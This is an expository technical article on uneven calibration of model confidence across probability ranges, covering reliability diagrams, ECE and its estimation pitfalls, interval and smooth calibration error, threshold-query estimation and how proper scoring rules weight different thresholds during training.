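# Uneven calibration across probability ranges, and what it does to decisions based on model confidence

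## What it means to be calibrated at one confidence level and not at another

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather service is calibrated at 80% if rain falls on about 80% of the days for which it gave an 80% chance of rain. A single case is little evidence either way, so one dry day does not refute an 80% forecast. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can also attach a probability to a forecast or to one of its own answers. It is calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

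Calibration is tested separately at each probability, so a forecaster can be calibrated at 30% and not at 70%. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints an early example, a 1920 table that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten-point bands. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29% (a share of 23%) and 6 of the 18 between 30 and 39% (33%), close to the forecast probabilities. But it followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40s (53%) and 6 of the 7 in the 70s (86%). The low forecasts were about right, and the higher ones were roughly ten points too low. The counts are small (one fewer rainy day would have lowered the share in the 40s to 47%), but rain was more frequent than forecast in every band from the 40s up.

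Uneven calibration matters because people and programs often act on only one part of the confidence range. For example, a company might send out a model's answers without review whenever the model's confidence is 0.90 or higher. The company then needs the model to be well calibrated from 0.90 upwards, and good calibration at 0.60 doesn't help.

### The calibration curve

If q is a stated probability, r(q) is the share of cases assigned that probability in which the event happened or the answer was right. The function r is the calibration curve. Perfect calibration means r(q) = q for every q from 0 to 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use this definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and add that no practical system achieves it.

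The local calibration error is the gap between q and r(q) at one value of q, or within one narrow interval. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) expresses it as q minus r(q). If a model's confidence is 0.9 and it is right 80% of the time, its error at 0.9 is 0.1. When q is confidence in an answer, a positive error means the model is overconfident at q, and a negative error means it is underconfident. The paper also proves that a classifier can be underconfident over a certain range of confidence levels, so it may be wrong to call a whole model overconfident or underconfident.

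Few cases in a real data set share exactly the same stated probability, so analysts group similar ones into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7. A reliability diagram plots each bin's share of right answers (vertical axis) against its average stated probability (horizontal axis). A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point at 0.95 across and 0.85 up represents answers that the model gave with an average confidence of 95% and got right 85% of the time. The local error is the point's vertical distance from the diagonal, here ten percentage points. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend also reading the distance horizontally, because analysts can change the model's probabilities but not the outcomes. The point is then too far to the right, and the model should have given those answers 85% confidence.

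The way a reliability diagram is drawn can mislead. If the analyst plots each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the bin's average stated probability, a perfectly calibrated model can appear to be off by up to half the width of a bin. Guo and colleagues point out that a plain diagram also leaves out how many cases each bin holds. A large gap may come from only three answers, while nearly all of the model's answers fall in another bin. Estimating the curve reliably requires enough cases in the part of the range that matters and carefully chosen bin boundaries.

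### Events, answers and the word "overconfident"

A stated probability can be about an event in the world. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts by language models, uses yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. When a model gives "yes" a certain probability, the event should happen in about that fraction of such cases. In question answering, the probability is about whether the model's own answer is correct. A model that answers "Canberra" with confidence 0.9 gives a probability that "Canberra" is right, but none for the other cities it might have named.

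Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguish differently between questions about the world and questions about the model. They treat the truth of a given answer as a fact about the world, even when the model proposed the answer. They consider whether a model will get a question right, before it has proposed any answer, to be a question about the model. They trained models to predict this too, and call the prediction P(IK), for "I know".

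When a model's probabilities are its confidence in its answers, a point below the diagonal on a reliability diagram means the model is overconfident. When they are probabilities of events, such a point can mean either overconfidence or underconfidence, because 20% for an event is also 80% against it. Suppose a model gives 20% to a large number of events and 10% of them happen. The point falls below the diagonal, but the model was underconfident, because it gave "no" a probability of 80% and "no" was right 90% of the time. If the model gives 80% to many events and 70% of them happen, the point is also below the diagonal, but here the model was overconfident.

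| Stated for the event | Events that happened | The stated number was | Relative to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | too high | not extreme enough |
| 20% | 30% | too low | too extreme |
| 80% | 70% | too high | too extreme |
| 80% | 90% | too low | not extreme enough |

A forecaster whose probabilities all run ten points high is underconfident below 50% and overconfident above it. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) handles this by defining overconfidence relative to the outcome the model favours. For event forecasts, it is simpler to call a probability too high, too low or too extreme.

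Multiple-choice questions can blur the distinction, since a model may give a probability to every option. Kadavath and colleagues plot all of these probabilities in their calibration charts, but their summary error mostly counts only the option the model rates highest. With four options, the highest probability is at least 0.25, while a chart of all options includes many smaller ones. Good calibration at 0.10 on such a chart therefore describes options the model did not rate highest. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that calibration of the top option alone is a much weaker property than calibration of all the probabilities, and that later authors have not always noticed the difference.

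### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, examines whether to use the tokens of the final answer, the reasoning before it, or some combination.

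Token probability depends on wording as well as truth. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability, however confident the model is in the claim. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability even though they name the same man. Lettered options mostly avoid this problem because the whole answer is one letter.

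Another method is to show the model its proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). The probability applies to the claim, however it is phrased. Lin and colleagues tested a similar method on arithmetic. For example, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answers 897 to "What is 952 − 55?", and the researchers then read the probability of "True" after that answer.

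The model can also state its confidence in words, as "61%" or "medium". This verbalized confidence needs no access to the model's internal numbers, which helps because most deployed models do not expose token probabilities (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, 2026). *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on models of that time that developers had tuned with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Verbalized confidence was typically better calibrated than token probability on three question sets, often with about half the average error.

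Sources of model confidence are not interchangeable, and even a single source can make the same answers look underconfident or overconfident depending on how it is read. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. It held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when reading its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt.

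A calibration curve applies only to a particular model and a particular method of obtaining its confidence. Anyone who wants the curve for a specific use will probably have to measure it themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent models.

### Good ranking, good numbers and the same average error

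Calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a model answers seven of ten questions correctly and its confidence is 0.7 on all ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three mistakes. If its confidence is instead 0.6 on each right answer and 0.5 on each wrong one, it ranks the answers perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because its accuracy is r(0.6) = 1 at the first level and r(0.5) = 0 at the second.

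The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when every answer has confidence 0.7, and 1 for the second set of numbers. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged.

Two common scores reward both qualities together. With y = 1 for a right answer (or an event that happened) and y = 0 otherwise, the penalties for a stated probability q are

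log loss = −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

Brier score = (q − y)²

and in each case the model's score is the average over all cases. Both are proper scoring rules: their expected value is lowest when the model states the true probability. A good score is still not proof of good calibration. In the ten-question example the constant 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21, while the badly calibrated numbers score 0.187, which is better, because they separate right from wrong.

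For calibration alone, the standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With N cases in bins numbered by m,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of cases in a bin, accₘ the share of them that are right and confₘ their average stated confidence. On a reliability diagram this is the area between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by how often the model uses each part of the range. The absolute value removes the direction of the error. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy. Across the question sets they gave to 11 models, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, an excess of nine points.

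Neither average shows at which confidence levels the error occurs. For example, two models could each answer 1,000 questions, 500 with confidence 0.60 and 500 with 0.95.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right among answers at 0.60 | 50% | 60% |
| Right among answers at 0.95 | 95% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 |
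| Wrong answers accepted at 0.90 or above | 25 | 75 |

Each model has a local error of 0.10 on half of its answers and none on the other half, so both have an ECE of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. The largest gap in any bin, which Guo and colleagues suggest watching in high-risk uses, is also the same for both. AUROC (0.78 against 0.66) and the Brier score (0.154 against 0.189, where lower is better) favour A, but neither measures how many mistakes will get past a particular cut-off.

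Suppose a company accepts every answer with a stated confidence of 0.90 or above without reading it, a threshold it chose by weighing the cost of mistakes against the cost of checking. If the 500 answers it accepts have a stated confidence of 0.95, it should expect 25 to be wrong. It gets 25 wrong answers with model A but 75 with model B, because model B's local error of 0.10 adds 50 wrong answers across the 500. Model A has an equally large local error, but at 0.60, where the company does not accept answers unread.

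## Measuring calibration in one part of the range

The company needs labelled cases (answers already marked right or wrong) to tell model A from model B. The analyst usually has to pool answers with similar confidences to estimate the calibration curve, and the pooling method can hide a local error or produce one that isn't real.

### Bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence range into intervals of the same length, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. Equal-count bins divide the answers, sorted by confidence, into groups of the same size. If most answers lie above 0.9, most of them fall into one or two equal-width bins, and the others are nearly empty. Equal-count bins divide the range above 0.9 finely, but one of them may stretch from 0.3 to 0.8.

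A wide bin can hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 200 answers at 0.91, of which 94% are right, and 200 at 0.99, of which 96% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated. Yet 4% of the answers at 0.99 are wrong, four times the 1% that the model's confidence implies.

A bin with few cases can show an error by chance, since one extra mistake among ten answers changes the bin's accuracy by ten points. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance errors accumulate instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of an image classifier. With 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the measured ECE was systematically well above its true value of zero. Equal-count bins gave less biased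 estimates. More bins show more detail but leave fewer cases in each, and the best number of bins grows with sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derived the number that minimises the bias for equal-width and equal-count bins.

### Kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing replaces bins with a moving average. With yᵢ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate at q is

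r̂(q) = Σᵢ K(q − qᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(q − qᵢ)

where the kernel K is a weight that shrinks as qᵢ gets further from q. Its width, the bandwidth, matters as much as the width of a bin. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses a bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1. With an ordinary kernel of that shape and width, an answer at 0.80 counts 61% as much as an answer at 0.90 in the estimate for 0.90. A dip in accuracy between 0.88 and 0.92 would mostly disappear. With a very small bandwidth, the curve instead follows individual mistakes.

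Smoothing can also create a false error at the ends of the range, where there are neighbours on only one side. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly over the range and the bandwidth is 0.1, the estimate at 1.0 is about 0.92 because it averages over answers below 1.0. This looks like eight points of overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a measure, smooth ECE, that averages the gaps between outcome and confidence, y − q, instead of the outcomes y. For a calibrated model these gaps average zero everywhere, so the false error disappears. Smooth ECE also uses a reflected kernel, which folds back any weight that would fall below 0 or above 1, and sets the bandwidth by a fixed rule.

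### Monotone fits

Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls as confidence rises. The usual algorithm starts at the lowest confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever accuracy drops from one to the next, so the data determine the bins. If three successive groups of 100 answers have accuracies of 80%, 90% and 86%, it merges the second and third into one flat step at 88%. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) recommends isotonic fits for reliability diagrams because they converge to the true curve as data accumulate, if the true curve rises. In one of its examples, ordinary binning produces a sharp false spike near 0.25, where cases are sparse.

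If accuracy falls as confidence rises over part of the range, an isotonic fit hides the fall. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation (2021)* notes that the fitted curve is flat there, which still indicates miscalibration but doesn't show its shape. Roelofs and colleagues defend assuming a rising curve. They argue that a model trained to maximise likelihood should have one given unlimited data, and that observed dips are mostly artefacts of small samples or mismatched data. The argument is weaker for confidence that a language model writes out as text, because that number need not come from such training.

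Isotonic fits are also unreliable at the top of the confidence range. If the 20 most confident answers all happen to be right, the curve ends at exactly 1.0, even if the true accuracy is lower. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that an isotonic fit has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, so testing the corrected probabilities requires new cases.

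With any of these methods, it helps to draw a consistency band, the range in which the estimated curve would usually fall if the model were calibrated. A curve inside the band could be off the diagonal by chance alone.

### Why the ends are hardest to measure

If the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the observed accuracy in n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.95 and n = 100, this is about 2.2 percentage points, so the observed accuracy will often land anywhere between 91% and 99%. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point takes 1,900 cases.

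The uncertainty in percentage points is largest in the middle of the range, but calibration is harder to measure at the ends because the error rate there is small.

| True accuracy | Standard error with 100 cases | Standard error as a share of the error rate | Standard error in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5.0 points | 10% | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 points | 20% | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 points | 44% | 0.46 |
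| 0.99 | 1.0 point | 99% | 1.01 |

If the true accuracy is 0.99, 37% of samples of 100 cases contain no mistakes, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1%. To conclude this with 95% confidence, the company needs a clean sample large enough that a 1% error rate would produce it at most 5% of the time. That requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or at least 299 cases. If the sample contains one mistake, the company needs about 470 cases. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

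The last column of the table uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 and halves the error rate. The probability scale suits a company that counts mistakes, because a one-point error means one extra wrong answer per hundred anywhere in the range. Log-odds are better for telling one failure in 100 from one in 1,000, because 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 2.3 in log-odds but by less than a point in probability, which barely affects ECE.

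Smoothing can use either the probability scale or the log-odds scale. *How Flawed Is ECE? (2024)* analyses a version of ECE smoothed on the log-odds scale. A step of 0.5 in log-odds runs from 0.50 to 0.62 in the middle of the range but only from 0.990 to 0.994 near the top. Smoothing in log-odds therefore preserves detail near 0 and 1, but makes estimates noisier if few answers fall there.

### When the model rounds

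Language models that state their confidence as a number tend to reuse a few round values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three values made up at least 78% of the confidence scores given by each of six models. The calibration curve is therefore well measured at only a few points, and any line drawn between them is guesswork. Raising the threshold for accepting answers from 0.91 to 0.94 changes little, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 can exclude a large share of answers if many have a stated confidence of exactly 0.95.

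Rounding also makes binned results depend on details that would otherwise hardly matter. For the same set of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Dai and Wang obtained an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. The treatment of bin edges matters too. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts a confidence of exactly 0.9 in the bin above, while *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) puts it in the bin below. Suppose a model gives 300 answers at 0.90, of which 84% are right, and 300 at 0.95, of which 94% are right. If both groups share the top bin, its gap is 3.5 points. If the answers at 0.90 go into the bin below, the top bin's gap is one point. Neither figure shows the six-point error at 0.90. A company that accepts answers at 0.90 or above should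 at least include those at exactly 0.90 when it measures the calibration of the answers it accepts.

The simplest remedy is to give each common confidence value its own bin. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95% about 408 times and was right in 89% of those cases. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the six-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

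*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE mostly reflects overall accuracy if nearly all answers have the same confidence. A model that always states a confidence of 0.90 has an ECE of zero on questions it gets right 90% of the time and 0.15 on a harder set where it gets 75% right.

### Errors within an interval

An analyst who cares only about confidences of at least t can compute ECE on those cases alone, dividing by their number instead of the total number of cases. With t = 0.90, model A from the earlier example has an error of 0 and model B has an error of 0.10, although their ordinary ECEs are equal.

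Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose a related measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* For each interval of stated probabilities, they average y − q (the outcome minus the stated probability) over all cases, counting cases outside the interval as zero, and take the absolute value. Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest of these values. Opposite errors can cancel within a long interval, but the maximum also includes the shorter intervals inside it, where they may not cancel.

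The average gap within an interval is at most the Cutoff Calibration Error divided by the interval's share of cases. If the measure is 0.01, an interval with half of all cases has an average gap of at most 0.02. For an interval with 2% of the cases, the limit is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful. The measure also doesn't show where the error lies, since it is 0.05 for both model A and model B. The company should therefore check the interval from 0.90 to 1 separately, as an audit of accepted answers would.

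Rossellini and colleagues prove that Cutoff Calibration Error can be estimated from data for any data distribution, but their guarantee is loose. With 10,000 cases, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.22 of the true value, with 95% confidence. Choosing one interval in advance removes the need to search over intervals, so the ordinary standard error applies. They also show that ECE has no comparable guarantee unless the model's output is mostly limited to a modest number of distinct values. Rounding the output helps because it leaves few values to check.

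### Smooth calibration error

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced smooth calibration error in 2008. Tiny changes in a forecast barely affect it, but they can make ECE jump. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common cases, one where the event always happens and one where it never does. A model that states 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it states 0.501 for the first and 0.499 for the second, its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Binning doesn't solve the problem, because the binned ECE of the changed forecasts is about 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins and about 0.5 with an even number, which puts a boundary at 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues advise users of binned ECE to shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result.

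Smooth calibration error is

smCE = max over ψ of E[ψ(q)(y − q)]

where E is the average over cases and ψ(q) is a weight between −1 and 1 that may change no faster than q itself. ECE results if ψ can be any function between −1 and 1, including one that jumps from −1 to 1 at 0.5. Without such jumps, the error in the example is only about 0.0005. Smooth calibration error also approximates the distance from calibration, which is how far the stated probabilities would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. Computing that distance exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known (*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance (2026)*).

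This tolerance of small changes can mislead anyone who uses a fixed threshold. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a model answers correctly 75% of the time, and states a probability of 0.749 for every right answer and 0.751 for every wrong one. Its smooth calibration error is tiny, but a rule that accepts answers at 0.75 or above accepts all the wrong ones and none of the right ones. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding random noise to the probabilities before deciding restores some protection. For a hard threshold, interval error is a more direct measure than smooth calibration error. Both can be estimated efficiently, unlike the general form of calibration decision loss, which measures the harm to decisions directly.

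### One yes-or-no query per case

All these methods require the stated probabilities, which users of many commercial models can't see. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one yes-or-no response per case, indicating whether the hidden probability is at least some threshold t. Users can get this response through interfaces that let them add a constant to a token's score before the model picks its output. For a question with two possible answers, subtracting ln(t/(1 − t)) from the score of "true" makes the model output "true" exactly when its probability for "true" is at least t. For t = 0.9, this means subtracting about 2.2.

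To estimate calibration error, Plaud and colleagues divide the cases into groups and query each group at a different bin edge. For the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, they average y − 0.85 over one group, counting cases that aren't above 0.8 as zero. They then subtract the same average for another group, this time counting only cases above 0.9. They use the midpoint, 0.85, because they can't see the actual probabilities. This gives a signed error for each bin, showing where in the range the model is off and in which direction.

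Hiding the probabilities makes the estimate less precise. The bound on its squared error shrinks as N^(−2/5), where N is the number of cases, compared with N^(−2/3) when the probabilities are visible. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes about 316 times as many cases, rather than about 32 times as many.

The same kind of query can estimate log loss, but the choice of thresholds matters. Log loss equals a weighted sum of penalties over all thresholds, with a penalty wherever the stated probability and the outcome fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The weight at t is 1/[t(1 − t)], which is 4 at 0.5 and 101 at 0.99. Drawing one random threshold per case therefore gives an unbiased estimate. If the thresholds are drawn uniformly, only one in 50 falls within 0.01 of 0 or 1, but those few dominate the result when the model makes confident mistakes. For an event that happened, the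 random threshold adds a variance of about 0.5 if the model had given the event a probability of 0.5, and 78 if it had given 0.01.

Plaud and colleagues therefore recommend drawing thresholds from the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which produces more values near 0 and 1. About one draw in eight falls within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and each of these draws gets a lower weight to compensate (32 instead of 101 at a threshold of 0.99). In their simulations, this kept the estimate much more stable when confident mistakes were common.

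They also tested the calibration estimate on four open models, using the ECE computed from the hidden probabilities as the reference. With one query per question, the estimate came much closer to the reference than asking the models to state their confidence did. Reconstructing each probability through repeated queries needed four or five queries per question to do as well. The method covers only questions with two possible answers, and it needs an interface that lets users adjust token scores.

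## How the training loss decides which probabilities are learned best

Training adjusts a model to lower a loss, which for language models is usually log loss on the next token. Log loss is a weighted sum of penalties over all thresholds, which is why Plaud and colleagues could estimate it from yes-or-no queries. Every proper loss is a sum of this kind, but the weights differ between losses and determine how much an error at 0.95 raises the loss compared with an equal error at 0.55.

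### Every proper loss is a mixture of decisions

Suppose someone has to say yes or no to an event. A wrong yes carries a penalty of c and a wrong no a penalty of 1 − c, scaled so that the two add up to 1. If the event has probability p, the average penalty is (1 − p)c for saying yes and p(1 − c) for saying no. Yes has the lower average penalty when p is above c, so c is also the decision threshold. With c = 0.9, for example, the penalty for sending a wrong answer is nine times the penalty for holding back a right one, so sending an answer is better only when its probability of being right is above 0.9.

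Someone who has only a stated probability q will say yes when q is above c. The cost of that decision is

e(y, q, c) = c if y = 0 and q > c (a wrong yes)

e(y, q, c) = 1 − c if y = 1 and q ≤ c (a wrong no)

and zero otherwise. Every proper loss L is a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds:

L(y, q) = ∫₀¹ e(y, q, c) ω(c) dc

The threshold weight ω(c) is never negative, and it is the only thing that distinguishes one proper loss from another, apart from added constants.

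The derivation is short if the loss is smooth. The expected loss of stating q is p L(1, q) + (1 − p) L(0, q). In a proper loss this is lowest at q = p, so its slope there is zero. If L′ is the slope with respect to q, then p L′(1, p) + (1 − p) L′(0, p) = 0 for every p. Rearranging gives

−L′(1, q) / (1 − q) = L′(0, q) / q

Call this common value ω(q). Then L′(0, q) = q ω(q) and L′(1, q) = −(1 − q) ω(q). Adding up the slopes, starting from a perfect prediction with a loss of zero, gives

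L(0, q) = ∫₀^q c ω(c) dc

L(1, q) = ∫_q^1 (1 − c) ω(c) dc

If the event doesn't happen, q led to a wrong yes at every threshold below it, and each of those thresholds adds its loss, c. If the event happens, q led to a wrong no at every threshold above it, and each of those adds 1 − c.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace the formula to Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill (1966), Leonard Savage (1971) and, in its most general form, Mark Schervish (1989). They added the interpretation of it as a mixture of yes-or-no decisions with different costs. Conversely, *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) states that any non-negative weight function produces a proper loss. The loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimizes its expected value, if every interval of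 thresholds has some weight.

The same reasoning gives the regret, which is the expected loss of stating q minus the expected loss of stating the true probability p:

regret(p, q) = ∫ |c − p| ω(c) dc, over the thresholds c between p and q

p and q lead to different decisions only at thresholds c between them, so only those thresholds contribute regret. There, q leads to the wrong decision, whose expected loss is |c − p| higher than that of the right one. If q is close to p, the total regret is about ½ ω(p)(q − p)².

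### Where common losses put their weight

Log loss weights each threshold c by ω(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)]. When the event happens, the loss is the integral of (1 − c)ω(c) = 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. A weight of 2 gives exactly (q − y)², and a weight of 1 gives half of that, which is minimized at the same q.

Boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers into one, minimises an exponential loss. Buja and colleagues converted this loss to the probability scale and found that its weight rises towards 0 and 1 even faster than that of log loss. All three belong to what they call the beta family,

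ω(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1)

where α and β control how much weight lies near 0 and near 1.

| Loss | α = β | ω(c) | Weight at 0.90, relative to 0.50 | Weight at 0.99, relative to 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosting loss | −1/2 | 1/[c(1 − c)]^(3/2) | 4.6 | 127 |
| Log loss | 0 | 1/[c(1 − c)] | 2.8 | 25 |
| Brier score | 1 | constant | 1 | 1 |
| Unnamed member of the family | 2 | c(1 − c) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
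| Error rate at a threshold of 0.50 | → ∞ | all weight at 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If α and β differ, more of the weight falls on one side of 0.5. As both grow with their ratio fixed, the weight concentrates around α/(α + β). *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses the family to score language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and state at each step how likely they are to succeed. Besides log loss and the Brier score, the paper reports a version with α = 2 and β = 4, whose weight peaks at 0.25.

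Losses differ widely in how they penalize errors near 0 and 1. Suppose a model states 0.60 for events with a true probability of 0.50, and 0.99 for events with a true probability of 0.89. Both errors are ten points, and each has a Brier regret of 0.01. The log-loss regret is 0.020 for the error at 0.60 and 0.169 for the error at 0.99, about eight times as much.

The number of cases matters as well as the weight ω. Each part of the range adds roughly (share of cases) × ½ω × (error)² to the average loss. A high weight at 0.99 therefore has little effect on training if the model hardly ever outputs 0.99.

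*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assumes that learning takes resources and argues that log loss should then lead to predictions at least as valuable as those from the Brier score, whatever the later decision. Log loss has a weight of at least 4 everywhere, against 2 for the Brier score, so it rewards finer distinctions between cases more at every threshold. The paper notes that this conclusion depends on holding the scale of the loss fixed. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant changes its weight without moving its minimum. Tripling the Brier score, for example, would raise its weight to 6, which is more than log loss has at probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79.

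### When the weights change the result

If a model can express the true probabilities and has enough data, minimising any strictly proper loss recovers them. How the loss weights different probabilities then affects only how quickly and precisely the model learns them. Log loss is the statistically efficient choice in this case because minimising it maximises the likelihood of the data.

A limited model can't match the true probabilities everywhere, so lowering its error at one probability can mean raising it at another. The loss's weights determine where the remaining error ends up. Buja and colleagues point out that such a model may be able to get the decision right at every threshold if it is fitted separately for each one, even though no single fit gets them all right.

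The way most models produce a probability also matters. A network first computes an unbounded number z, the logit, and then converts it with the sigmoid function, q = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training changes z in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to z, which is

(q − y) ω(q) q(1 − q)

The factor q(1 − q) comes from the sigmoid, which is nearly flat near 0 and 1. Under log loss, this factor cancels ω(q) exactly, so the slope is q − y. Under the Brier score it remains, so the slope is 2(q − y)q(1 − q). The table gives the slope for an event that didn't happen.

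| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier score | Boosting loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 32 |

Under the Brier score, a mistake made with 99.9% confidence moves the logit less than a hundredth as much as a mistake made with 50% confidence. Training can therefore take a long time to correct a badly overconfident prediction. Sharma (2026) notes in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* that any loss with a bounded weight allows the slope of the loss with respect to the logit to vanish near probabilities of 0 and 1.

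Boosting loss has the opposite weakness, because a few confident mistakes or wrong labels can dominate the fit. Log loss lies between the two. Its slope is never more than 1, but unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit. This difference also matters when developers use log loss and the Brier score as rewards for stated confidence, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does.

### A model with one adjustable number

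A small example shows both effects. A model outputs q = σ(βx) for input x, where β is the only trainable parameter. (This β is unrelated to the one in the beta family.) The inputs x = 1 and x = 4 are equally common, and their true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.90.

No single value of β fits both probabilities. The log-odds of 0.80 are 1.39, which requires β = 1.39, while the log-odds of 0.90 are 2.20, which requires 4β = 2.20, or β = 0.55. Even with unlimited data, minimizing the two losses gives different compromise values of β.

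| | True probability | Fit by log loss (β ≈ 0.67) | Fit by Brier score (β ≈ 1.31) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| x = 4 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| Average squared error | | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Average log-loss regret | | 0.028 | 0.103 |

The log-loss fit is 14 percentage points too low at x = 1 and about three too high at x = 4. The Brier fit is almost exact at x = 1, but at x = 4 it implies a 1 in 200 chance that the event doesn't happen, when the true chance is 1 in 10.

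At the minimum of the loss, the two inputs' contributions to the gradient with respect to β cancel. Under log loss, each contribution is x(q − p), so the error at x = 1 must be four times the error at x = 4 and have the opposite sign. Under the Brier score, each contribution also includes the factor q(1 − q), which is 0.167 at x = 1 and 0.005 at x = 4, so the error at x = 4 is about eight times as large as the error at x = 1.

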